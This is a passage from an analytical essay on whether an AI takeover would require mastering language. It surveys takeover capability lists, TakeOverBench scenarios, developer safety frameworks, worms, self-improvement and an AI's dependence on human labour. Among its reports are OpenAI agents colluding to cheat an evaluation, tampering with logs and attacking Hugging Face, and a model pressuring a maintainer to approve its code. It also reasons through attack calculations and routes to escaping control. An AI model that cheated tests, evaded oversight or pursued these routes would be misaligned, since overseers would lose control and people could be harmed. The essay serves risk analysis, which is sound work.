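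All these probabilities are invented, and both results depend on what happens after a failure. In the ten-step plan, one failure ends the plan. If the AI could instead try each step up to five times without anyone noticing, each step would succeed about 97% of the time, and the whole plan's chance of success would rise from almost zero to about 73%, even with forgeries of the same quality.

In the example with 500 targets, nobody warns anybody else. Suppose instead that the AI approaches people one at a time, and that each has a 1% chance of falling for the message and a 5% chance of raising an alarm that ends the campaign. An alarm is then five times as likely as a success to come first. The AI's overall chance of success drops from 99% to about 17%, and adding more targets doesn't help. Sending all the messages at once would help if the AI needed only a quick theft and could finish before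 the alarm had any effect.

Mass fraud comes close to the favourable case, but an attempt to take over a country doesn't, because the people who received the forged orders would talk to one another and have a strong interest in finding out who sent them.

Power gained by impersonation is also hard to keep. A thief can keep stolen money after the victim finds out, but someone who commands people by pretending to be their leader loses that command when those people speak to the real leader. The Arup fraud lasted about two weeks from first message to police report, and it collapsed once the employee contacted headquarters. To rule by impersonation, an AI would have to keep real leaders from reaching their subordinates, or answer the subordinates' questions so well that nobody checked. Answering that well would require the sustained understanding of people that imitation was supposed to make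 unnecessary.

People can also use defences that don't require them to hear or see whether something is fake. A company can require staff to call back on a known number before moving money. Lyu recommends cryptographic signatures that show where a recording came from. BIFOLD, one of the institutes behind the Braunschweig trial, reports that the researchers advise assuming that personalised phishing will compromise some accounts, and containing the damage. Heiding and colleagues found that an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones, although they tested it on only 18 legitimate emails.

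Two things could still help the AI. One successful deception might give it a password to computers that it could then exploit without deceiving anyone else. The growing distrust that Müller and Choong found could also help, because if people no longer believe recordings, a president who appears on television to disown a forged order may have trouble convincing them. But the same distrust would make people less likely to believe the AI's next forged order, and if they believed nobody, neither the AI nor anyone else would control them.

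### One forged order in a crisis

A defender of surface imitation can reply that some deceptions do all their damage at once. If two nuclear powers were close to war, a commander might get a call in the voice of the head of government ordering an attack. The commander would need to believe it for only a few minutes, because exposing the fake after the missiles had landed would not undo the damage.

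A launch order would probably be hard to forge with a cloned voice, because armed forces authenticate such orders with codes. A false report that an attack has begun, or a fake video of a massacre, might work better, because it could push leaders into giving a real order through the proper channels when they feel they cannot wait for confirmation.

These crises are rare, so the forger couldn't count on 500 attempts. With a 1% chance in each of five crises, the chance of at least one success would be about 5%. That would be a poor success rate for a fraudster, but an alarmingly high chance of nuclear war. So the danger raised in the reply is serious, though the numbers are again invented and the forger, human or machine, would still have to choose the moment and the message.

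But the danger is catastrophe, which is different from takeover. A catastrophe is enormous and possibly irreversible harm, but it needn't leave the AI in power. An AI that started a nuclear war with a forged report could kill millions of people without gaining control over the survivors, and it might destroy the power stations and data centres it runs on. A war could help an AI take over if the AI were ready to exploit the chaos, but the AI would then have to get machines repaired and people organised, and a forged voice would be of little use for most of that work.

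Even if every premise of the argument from pronouns is true, a program that can't tell what "it" refers to could still produce a cloned voice convincing enough to trigger a war.

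## Which capabilities do researchers think a takeover would require?

Since 2023, several groups of researchers have listed the capabilities that could let an AI system cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Nobody has seen an AI takeover, so the researchers worked from imagined scenarios and from experiments on parts of them. All three main lists include persuasion, but none includes language comprehension, and only one group explains the omission.

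### The three lists

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine "dangerous capabilities" that developers should test for. Allan Dafoe, who had replied to Etzioni in 2016, was a co-author. The list covers much more than takeover, because the paper is about any harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a war between states or the disempowerment of governments, whether the AI acts on its own or a person misuses it.

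The second list is in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a survey of research that more than 100 experts helped produce. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) name seven capabilities relevant to *loss of control*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Loss of control is broader than takeover, since an AI could escape its developers without gaining power over anyone.

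The newest list has eight capabilities. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues compiled it from earlier accounts of how people might lose control of an AI, in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026).

| Capability | Shevlane and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | Uuk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Yes, with manipulation | Yes | Yes |
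| Deception | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and whether it is being tested) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planning and acting alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copying itself and surviving elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Theory of mind | Only within other entries | Yes | – |
| Evading oversight | Only within other entries | Yes | Only within other entries |
| Political strategy | Yes | – | – |
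| Cyber-offence | Yes | – | – |
| Acquiring weapons | Yes | – | – |
| Developing AI | Yes | – | – |
| Self-preservation | – | – | Yes |
| Reward hacking | – | – | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralisation | – | – | Yes |
| Language comprehension | Left out deliberately | – | – |

The last three entries on Uuk and colleagues' list mostly describe what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. *Self-preservation* here means resisting shutdown. *Reward hacking* is exploiting a flaw in the scoring used to train the system. *Goal misgeneralisation* is learning a goal that fits the training examples but leads to unintended behaviour in other situations.

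Five capabilities are on all three lists, but the lists aren't independent. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the 2026 report, also co-wrote the 2023 paper, and Uuk and colleagues rely on the report's first edition for their account of persuasion. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which also cites that first edition, has a similar list that includes persuasion and adds earning or seizing money and computing power.

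### Where is language comprehension?

Shevlane and colleagues write that they left out many generally useful capabilities, such as browsing the internet and "understanding text", even though these could be relevant. The omission therefore doesn't mean they thought a dangerous AI could do without language comprehension.

The other capabilities they list also require a great deal of skill with language. An AI capable of deception, as they describe it, can construct believable false statements, predict how a lie will affect a person, and keep track of what it must withhold. One capable of political strategy can model many actors in a complicated social setting. Even self-proliferation, which sounds purely technical, could include escaping by "suborning an engineer".

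The list's purpose is probably another reason for the omission. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to identify dangerous models. By 2023 every leading general-purpose model could read ordinary text fairly well, so a reading test would have done little to distinguish the dangerous ones.

Bengio and colleagues and Uuk and colleagues don't explain the omission, but their entries on persuasion and deception also involve dealing with people, mostly in words. The omission therefore doesn't support the view that surface imitation would be enough, though it doesn't establish the opposite either. Shevlane and colleagues point out that an AI can sometimes get a missing capability from its user, hired workers or another AI, so a person or another AI could communicate on its behalf.

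Only the 2026 report gives theory of mind its own entry. Listing it separately from persuasion makes sense because, in Moore and colleagues' game, OpenAI's o3 persuaded people while asking them almost nothing about what they knew or wanted.

Bengio and colleagues define every capability in their table only by a system's observable outputs and their effects. A model that reliably predicts what people believe has theory of mind in this sense, however it does so. Mitchell's argument that a machine trained only on text cannot understand the world would therefore not rule out such a machine having theory of mind.

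### Useful is not the same as necessary

The lists mostly cover capabilities that would be helpful, whereas the takeover argument depends on which ones are necessary. Shevlane and colleagues chose capabilities that would help an AI exert influence, threaten security or evade oversight. They call their list non-exhaustive, as do Bengio and colleagues. An AI might take over without some of the listed capabilities, or have them all and still fail.

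Bengio and colleagues write that experts don't agree on "exactly what combination or level of capabilities would be required". The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), went further, stating that experts did not know which combinations would be enough, "if any", and that the answer would depend on the safeguards in place and where people used the AI. Better safeguards would raise the minimum capabilities required.

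This dependence on circumstances makes it hard to write a fixed list of requirements. The fraudsters who robbed Arup had to deceive a finance employee because only he could send the money. An AI that a company had already authorised to make payments wouldn't have to deceive anybody. Bengio and colleagues name three features of an AI's surroundings that affect what it would need: how critical the systems it works with are, what resources and channels it can reach, and what it has permission to do. The more of each people grant it, the less it has to obtain by persuasion or hacking. An AI must also tend to use its capabilities against people's wishes, and a list of abilities can't show whether it would.

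Uuk and colleagues make the stronger claim that their eight properties are "necessary contributors" to loss of control, though they don't describe the set as known to be sufficient. Their own paper doesn't support calling all eight necessary. Reward hacking arises from a badly specified reward, while goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the specification is correct, so a system could go wrong through either one without the other.

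The case for calling persuasion necessary is also weak. Uuk and colleagues summarise six accounts of how people might lose control of AI, and their summaries mention deception and planning but not persuasion. They describe persuasion as "a generally useful skill" for achieving various goals, including evading human control. That is a good reason to list it as a relevant capability, but it doesn't show that no AI could take over without it.

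### Four scenarios on TakeOverBench

One project does match capabilities to particular routes to takeover. Otto (2026), in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, announced the website on 22 January on behalf of two campaign groups, PauseAI, which wants a temporary halt to training the most powerful AI systems, and the Existential Risk Observatory. TakeOverBench tracks how well AI systems do on public tests of the capabilities in Shevlane and colleagues' list, and it presents four scenarios:

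| How AI takes over | Capabilities listed |
|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Seven, including situational awareness, long-horizon planning, cyber-offence and self-proliferation |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Six, including the same four |
| Collusion among AIs in powerful positions | Three: long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy |
| Self-improvement | One: AI development |

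The campaigners who created the site label these capabilities "required" and claim that takeover scenarios of each kind "become possible" once AIs have them, which amounts to claiming that the capabilities are both necessary and sufficient. Shevlane and colleagues make neither claim, and they left the question of which combinations would be most dangerous to further research. The campaigners say they wrote the scenarios themselves and then linked them to the capabilities.

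TakeOverBench's page *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* gives four sources: a post by the AI company Anthropic about a cyber-espionage campaign, a 2017 news story in which Vladimir Putin predicts that the leader in AI will rule the world, an article on AI and manipulation, and a paper on the difficulty of giving AI the right goals. The page has no argument for why these sources imply exactly six capabilities. An AI trying to rule by persuasion would plausibly need to make long plans. It's much less clear that it would need to hack computers or copy itself, since a persuasive enough AI might get people to do both for it.

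TakeOverBench's *AI takes over by self-improving* lists only AI development as a capability, but it describes an AI whose repeated improvements lead to "capabilities for autonomy, resource acquisition, and influence". The AI therefore gains influence along the way, so the scenario isn't a clear counterexample to the argument from language. AI development is the capability it starts with, and the page doesn't list those it would have at the moment of takeover. The persuasion scenario seems to list the capabilities the AI uses during the takeover, so the totals of one and six aren't comparable.

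The self-improvement scenario is compatible with one meaning of "must first master language", that an AI needs command of language when it takes over. It challenges another, the forecast that engineers will see machines master language before they build anything dangerous, because an AI that specializes in AI research might be dangerous before it masters language.

Bostrom, one of the scenario's sources, has written at length about whether one skill can produce the others. In a forum comment, Barten gives a reason to doubt that it can. AI depends on algorithms, computing power and data, but Barten argues that self-improvement works only on the algorithms, so it might stop far below superintelligence.

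The collusion scenario also leaves out persuasion, perhaps because it begins with AIs already in powerful positions. Somebody would first have to put them there. The AIs would then have to coordinate with one another, and most models did that badly in Rocca and colleagues' word game.

TakeOverBench acknowledges that experts may disagree about how likely the scenarios are and that some test scores may not reflect the dangerous capability well. Its assignments are best read as hypotheses from campaigners who have thought about the subject and want people to take the danger seriously. None of the sources it cites tests these assignments.

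### How good is the evidence that AI has these capabilities?

Uuk and colleagues didn't try to find out whether their eight properties would add up to a loss of control. They asked how well existing experiments show that AI systems have each one. They chose 19 influential or relevant studies, some of which covered more than one property, and this gave them 25 pairs of a study and a property to assess. Three of the authors rated each pair on three kinds of validity:

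- *Construct validity* is whether the experiment measures the intended property. A test of persuasion might really be measuring how well a model writes.
- *Content validity* is whether it covers the whole property, as opposed to one narrow part.
- *External validity* is whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

The raters rated each kind of validity "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority rating became the score. Fixed rules then turned a study's three scores into a label. If any score was "insufficient", the study's evidence was labelled "speculative". Otherwise, a study with at least two "reasonable" scores counted as strong evidence and made the property "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on the direction of the result. Any other study made it "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". Uuk and colleagues combined the studies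 of each property using similar rules, then worked out what stricter or more generous raters might have concluded.

| Property | Studies | Strict raters | Actual result | Generous raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Agency (planning and acting alone) | 3 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
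| Reward hacking | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Speculative | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Highly implausible | Weakly implausible | Weakly plausible |

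The verdict on persuasion depends on a randomised trial by Salvi and others of how persuasive models are in conversation, and a test by Benton and others in which people made decisions under time pressure. Both studies found that models did better than the baseline. Uuk and colleagues thought the first generalised poorly to real life because its participants were too alike and its conditions too controlled, and that the second covered only a narrow part of persuasion. Both studies received "proceed with caution" on all three counts, but one rater marked the first study "insufficient" on external validity. Two different raters marked the second study "insufficient", one on content validity and the other on external validity. Persuasion would have been rated "speculative" if two of the 18 individual ratings, one for each study, had been harsher.

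The labels describe the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the risk. Uuk and colleagues say that "weakly plausible" doesn't mean a risk is unlikely. A flawed experiment can point to a real danger. The eight labels can't be multiplied or averaged into an estimate for takeover, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties combine. Uuk and colleagues also call loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", which summarises the state of the research on its parts.

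No study scored "reasonable" on external validity, and perhaps no study of the most dangerous properties could do so responsibly. For example, the most convincing test of whether an AI can survive on the open internet would be to release it there. Some of the missing evidence may come from accidents instead. In July 2026, Mythos 5 pressed a real software maintainer to approve its code. This happened outside the laboratory, but it was a single attempt and it failed.

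The ratings themselves may also be unreliable. All three raters agreed on 45 of the 75 scores, but nearly four-fifths of their individual ratings were "proceed with caution", so much of this agreement could be due to chance. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, it tends to run low when most ratings fall into one category, and a measure designed for such cases gave 0.67. The raters had also seen some comments by AI models on the studies' weaknesses, so their judgements weren't fully independent. And because Uuk and colleagues favoured influential studies, they probably included too many striking positive results. They argue that this makes the weak overall verdict more telling.

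The review's largest limitation is its age. Uuk and colleagues stopped looking for studies in August 2025, and the models in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier. The review therefore omits Hackenburg and colleagues' trials, which are much better evidence of persuasiveness than either study in the review, because they used expert human opponents and one measured real donations.

Age may also explain part of a disagreement about situational awareness. Uuk and colleagues judge it "weakly implausible", yet Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models now regularly identify test questions as tests. The rest of the disagreement is about definition. Uuk and colleagues discount many of the positive results because a model may remember a published test from its training text, which is different from knowing about itself. That distinction matters less to someone relying on the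 test than to someone who wants to know what the model understands, because a model that recognises a test from memory can still behave better than usual while taking it. However, a model relying on memory would not recognise a new test.

Considering the properties together, Bengio and colleagues reached a conclusion similar to Uuk and colleagues'. They judged that AI systems showed early forms of the relevant capabilities, mostly in laboratories, but not at levels that would allow a loss of control. Agents still failed at long tasks, lost track of their progress and couldn't complete key steps of copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks of companies that rent out computing power. Some of these findings quickly became outdated. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported growing evidence that leading models can plan and carry out attacks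 in pursuit of broader goals, especially with their safeguards lowered.

### How developers treat persuasion

AI companies have disagreed about whether persuasion is a capability that should make them hold back a model. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, OpenAI tracked four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. A model would have reached the highest level for persuasion, "critical", if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests.

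In April 2025, OpenAI cut the list to three, and persuasion was one of the categories it dropped. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on new risks of severe harm, and OpenAI said persuasion risks didn't fit its criteria. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would handle them outside the framework. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

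In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that many problems of persuasion call for a response from society but didn't think this excused OpenAI, and pointed to the old "critical" threshold. The objection is fair, because an AI that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests would have most of what a takeover by persuasion requires, and society might be unable to respond. None of the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested comes close, but thresholds are meant to prepare for models that don't exist yet.

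Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 as a "critical capability level", its term for a threshold of serious danger. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google DeepMind (2026) described this threshold as "exploratory" in March 2026. By then its researchers were running experiments to measure how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries to. They randomly assigned participants to a model instructed to steer them, a model without such instructions, or no AI.

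Google DeepMind kept its threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026. The framework lists harmful manipulation under misuse, alongside weapons and hacking. Its section on misalignment, which covers AI acting against its developers' wishes, has levels for stealth, situational awareness and AI research. The manipulation threshold is therefore mainly for a person who uses an AI to manipulate others. An AI that manipulated people to gain power for itself would fall under misalignment, which has no separate level for persuasion.

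OpenAI's later, separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber-offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. European rules may be part of the reason, since Uuk and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to assess four systemic risks, including loss of control.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was again revising its Preparedness Framework, after an AI attack on Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. OpenAI said it was revising the framework because its forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for hacking.

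## Could a system take over without persuading anyone?

OpenAI's concern about Astra was hacking, and a hacker can get into a computer without anyone's agreement. If an AI could gain lasting power this way, the first premise of the takeover argument, that takeover requires influence over people, would be false.

"Mastering language" covers three skills that a takeover might require separately. *Reading* is getting usable information from text, such as a manual or an error message. *Producing* is writing or saying something that a person or another machine can act on. *Changing minds* is getting people to believe or do something they otherwise wouldn't. A program can have one of these skills without the others. A spam filter reads but never writes. The fake Biden call was meant to change what voters did, but it didn't involve reading anything.

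### Bostrom's six superpowers

In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers which skills would matter most to an AI that wanted to control the world. Katja Grace's reading guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, lists six "cognitive superpowers":

| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
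| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support and steering what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing computers, money and infrastructure, or escaping |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI that merely hacks better than any single person doesn't qualify.

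Only social manipulation is mainly about dealing with people, and Bostrom thinks an AI could acquire it later. According to Bookpill, a book-summary site, he claims that an AI with enough skill at intelligence amplification has every other intellectual ability within "indirect reach", because it can build new mental modules as needed. A blog's chapter summary, *Superintelligence* (2020), quotes his examples, which include empathy, political acumen and other powers "stereotypically wanting in computer-like personalities", and Etzioni's joke relies on much the same stereotype.

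Like TakeOverBench's self-improvement scenario, the one Grace summarises isn't a counterexample to premise 1. The AI first improves itself and then prepares in secret, pretending to be nice and escaping human control if it has to, so it is already influencing its developers.

An AI might also use other superpowers to gain the rest. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* suggests that an AI could use social manipulation to get human AI researchers to help it, or pay for help with money from business or hacking. But these plans depend on people even more than Bostrom's does, since someone has to agree to help.

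Ernest Davis, who helped design the Winograd Schema Challenge, doubts that more intelligence would bring correspondingly more power. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their dominance over other animals. In a review that Grace quotes, Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but doesn't rule over mice, and Davis asks whether a supercomputer might relate to us in the same way.

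One comment on the guide suggests that humans became powerful because they got better at passing on knowledge, not because of general intelligence. If so, language could matter for a reason the takeover argument leaves out. AIs might gain power by sharing what they learn with one another, without talking to humans at all.

### More than one way to a catastrophe

Critics of takeover scenarios often say that a takeover requires a long series of events, and that preventing any one event would be enough to stop it. Kaj Sotala (2019) answers in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* that there are many separate routes to disaster, so blocking one leaves the others open.

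Sotala also distinguishes two levels of advantage. An AI with a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term, could achieve "complete world domination". One with a *major strategic advantage* could cause a catastrophe, meaning serious global harm with at least ten million deaths. An AI that destroyed itself and most of humanity in the same attack would have had only a major advantage.

In his summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), Sotala warns that researchers who look only for superintelligence could miss a "dumb" AI that has just the abilities it needs. He discusses three abilities that could do enormous damage: social manipulation, which consists of changing people's minds, and cyberwarfare and biological warfare, which do not.

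An AI might also attack before it was sure of winning. Sotala uses a simple model from Carl Shulman. Let P be the AI's estimate of its chance of success, and let S, F and C be the values it places on success, failure and continued cooperation. It attacks if

P × S + (1 − P) × F > C,

which means that P must be greater than (C − F)/(S − F). Suppose that S is 100, F is 0 and C is 20. The AI attacks if it thinks its chance of success is above 20%. If it expects its developers to replace it soon, cooperation is worth less to it. With C at 2, a chance of just over 2% would be enough. Such an AI could do terrible harm without the abilities that lasting control requires.

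The chance of takeover depends on whether the routes to it share a step, as well as on how many routes there are. Suppose there are four independent routes, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. But if every route also needs the same final step, and that step has a 10% chance of success, the total falls to about 6%. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters whether premise 1 is true. It claims that all routes to takeover share the step of getting people to do things.

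The next table gives a judgement for four broad routes. None of these answers comes from an experiment on takeover.

| Route | Reading | Producing | Changing minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | Not for a simple worm, but yes for an AI agent that adapts to what it finds | Code and commands, plus messages if several agents cooperate | Often unnecessary for getting in, but probably needed for keeping control |
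| Self-improvement | Yes, if it builds on human research | Mainly code | Not while its developers want the work done |
| New technology or weapons | Yes, to use existing science | Designs and instructions | Only if the work needs people who might refuse |
| Power that people hand over | Depends on the job | Depends on the job | Little, if good results are enough to win trust |

### Worms that spread without understanding

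A *computer worm* is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one that reached roughly 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. It made so many copies of itself that many machines became too slow to use, though it deleted nothing. Administrators removed it within days.

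NotPetya did far more damage in June 2017. It spread from Ukraine to companies worldwide, including the shipping firm Maersk, which had to rebuild much of its computer network. The White House estimated the total cost at more than $10 billion. A month earlier, according to Sotala, the WannaCry worm had infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries and disrupted health care.

None of these worms understood language. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but its makers had written it in advance, and victims who paid couldn't get their files back. Etzioni said that viruses can do great damage without intelligence.

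But the worms had no power over anyone once the damage was done. Repair crews wiped the machines and restored what they could, and nothing in the code could bargain with them, find out what they planned or give them a reason to stop. If anyone gained from NotPetya, it was the people who released it. (The American and British governments blamed the Russian military.)

### What AI agents could do by 2026

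An AI agent can adapt to a network in ways that a worm can't. AISI's "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial exploration to full control, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview carried out the attack from start to finish. The model also succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

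Without retries, each of the 32 steps would have to work about 98% of the time for the whole attack to have an even chance of succeeding. An agent that can retry a failed step without setting off an alarm needs a much lower success rate per attempt.

The result is limited evidence about takeover. AISI told the model to attack, gave it network access, and used vulnerable networks. Controlling a company's computers also gives an attacker much less power than controlling the company, because staff can disconnect the machines.

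The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 was real. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, and about 1,200 of them, each in a separate sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), began using an unauthorised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three investigators learned during six days on OpenAI's premises. Two of them worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, organisations that study risks from advanced AI.

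According to Greenblatt's summary, the agents found a way to cheat on every task in the test within four hours. They then spent days working together on ways to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them worked together to attack Hugging Face. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked it mainly to understand how the scoring program worked.

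The agents read and produced a lot of text to do this, but they used it to share work with other agents, and they were trying to fool a scoring program. The second premise, that influence requires communication with people, therefore leaves out an important use of language. An AI that can't persuade a single voter could still use language to organise hundreds of copies of itself. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra calls the incident a major warning shot and says it might be the last one we get.

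The agents gained no lasting power from it. OpenAI says it worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. It could contain them because they depended on its computers. If they had moved to computers outside OpenAI's control, they would have been harder to stop, but they would still have needed machines and electricity that people maintain.

### From control of computers to power over people

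The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction for general readers, describes how hacking might lead to lasting power. In its scenario, a superintelligence infects every computer in the world, including those that target nuclear weapons. It then forces people to bargain with it and obtains the resources for its own industrial base.

The FAQ assumes that an AI could reach the nuclear weapons through a network, which is far from certain. Even if it could, it would have to communicate with people to bargain with them. It would need to make a threat that they understood and believed, and work out whether they were keeping their side of the deal. This scenario therefore supports premise 1, although the AI would frighten people instead of winning them over.

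The FAQ's other example is Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who became a multibillionaire after posting a design on an internet forum. The FAQ presents this as technical skill turning into wealth, but a digital currency is worth something only if other people accept it, so Nakamoto had to explain the idea and convince people to adopt it.

Loopholes in rules may be a better example of gaining wealth without persuasion. In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security researcher Bruce Schneier argues that a hacker can attack any system of rules, including the tax code. American tax law, with its regulations and rulings, runs to about 70,000 pages. Technology companies paid less tax by moving profits through Irish and Dutch subsidiaries, without anyone having to change the law. Schneier cites estimates that American companies avoided nearly $200 billion in tax in 2017.

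An AI that searched for legal loopholes would need to read extremely well, but it wouldn't have to change anyone's mind about what the law should be. Its gains would still depend on people, because courts have to enforce its contracts, banks have to honour its accounts, and lawmakers can close the loopholes, even if slowly.

### Self-improvement

An AI that improves itself would probably start by reading human research and writing code. It wouldn't have to persuade its developers, because they would be paying for the work and hoping it succeeded.

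The *Superintelligence FAQ* illustrates how fast this could happen. Suppose the first breakthrough takes nine days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Any number of breakthroughs would then take less than 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90 days in total. By the end of March, an AI that started on 1 January would be improving faster than anyone could follow.

The calculation assumes that no step in the process has a fixed delay. If the AI had to wait one day after each breakthrough for people to install or repair equipment, the first hundred breakthroughs would take about 190 days, and the pace would never exceed one a day. Sotala (2016) similarly argues in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that an AI can speed up hardware design only to the extent that it doesn't need people to make the chips, though he adds that much of this manufacturing may already be automated by then.

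The delay might not matter at first. In what Sotala calls a *hardware overhang*, the world already has more computing power than its software can use well. A better algorithm could then bring a sudden jump in ability without any new factories. But the more intelligent AI would still have to use one of the other routes to take control.

### New technology and weapons

Designing a new technology requires knowledge of science, most of which an AI would get by reading. If people then build the technology, the AI has to instruct them. If the technology is dangerous, the AI probably also has to hide the technology's purpose or find people who don't mind. Fully automatic laboratories and factories would remove the need for human workers.

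Sotala points out that mass destruction doesn't require superhuman ability. The United States and Russia could probably kill most of humanity with the nuclear weapons they already have, and he thinks the values of the people in key positions have prevented it. How much skill an AI would need depends on how good the world's defences are.

An attack on the human economy, like a war started by a forged report, could cut off the AI's own electricity and spare parts. Sotala expects an AI to be more willing to attack if it can choose its targets precisely or rebuild what it destroys. If it can do neither, its most useful weapon may be one it only threatens to use, and a threat works only if people receive it and believe it.

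### Power that people hand over

People might let an AI act freely, so it might not have to seize anything. Sotala lists several reasons they might do so: profit or pressure from competitors, crime or terrorism, ethical beliefs, confidence that the AI is safe, and desperation, as when someone is close to death. An AI could also have power without formal authority. He imagines one that only advises a company, but its advice has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it.

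Military systems already show how human control can shrink. Sotala describes American plans to move from weapons that wait for a person's command to weapons that a person only supervises and can stop. Operators of some missile defense systems have a few seconds to accept or overrule the computer's plan, which may be too little time for a meaningful decision.

People may also trust machines more than they should. Schneier describes an experiment at the Georgia Institute of Technology in which a robot guided 26 people badly through a building. In a simulated emergency soon afterwards, all of them still followed it. Most did so even when it pointed to a dark room with no clear exit. The robot was there and seemed to have the job of showing people the way out, but it hadn't argued with anyone.

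Trust earned through good results is the best evidence that an AI could gain influence without persuasion. A system that balances an electricity grid may read only measurements, and people will give it more to do if the lights stay on. Premise 1 still holds, since the system does influence people on a large scale, but the steps after it fail. An AI that people trust because of its results needn't have communicated with them in any ordinary sense, or understood them.

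Authority that people give freely isn't yet a takeover, which by definition is against humanity's will. The difference appears only when people try to take the authority back. In the discussion of Grace's guide, one participant worries about a trading program that gains a large share of the world's wealth. Another replies that governments would close the stock markets for good before letting one trader dominate them so completely. If people can do that, the program has much less power than its wealth suggests.

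### Who would keep the power on?

In all four routes, the AI would depend on work that people now do. Its computers need electricity, cooling and replacement parts. People run the power stations, mine the raw materials, drive the trucks and repair power lines after storms. An army also needs people, including those who maintain its drones. To stay in control, the AI would have to get these people's cooperation, coerce them or replace them.

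An AI with money could pay people to cooperate. Most employees have never met the owners of the company they work for, and they do their jobs without needing to hear from them. Paying people takes only ordinary business language, which requires much less skill than converting an opponent. But it works best while workers don't know or don't care who they work for. If a government declared that helping the AI was treason, wages alone might not be enough.

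Coercion can change what people do without changing what they think. The AI would still have to communicate its threats, notice who disobeyed, and punish them reliably enough that others believed the threats. It would also need people or machines as enforcers. It would have to keep the people loyal, as dictators must with their soldiers, and it would depend on whoever repaired the machines.

Robots could remove the need for human workers, but even almost complete automation might not be enough. Suppose that keeping a data centre and its power supply running takes 200 kinds of job, and machines can do 190 of them. The people who do the other ten could still eventually shut everything down by staying at home, although the AI could run for a while on stored parts and fuel. The robots would also have to come from factories that need people at first.

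People could depend on the AI too. If hospitals, food deliveries and water supplies relied on systems it controlled, a strike against it would also hurt the strikers and their families.

### The reply from automation

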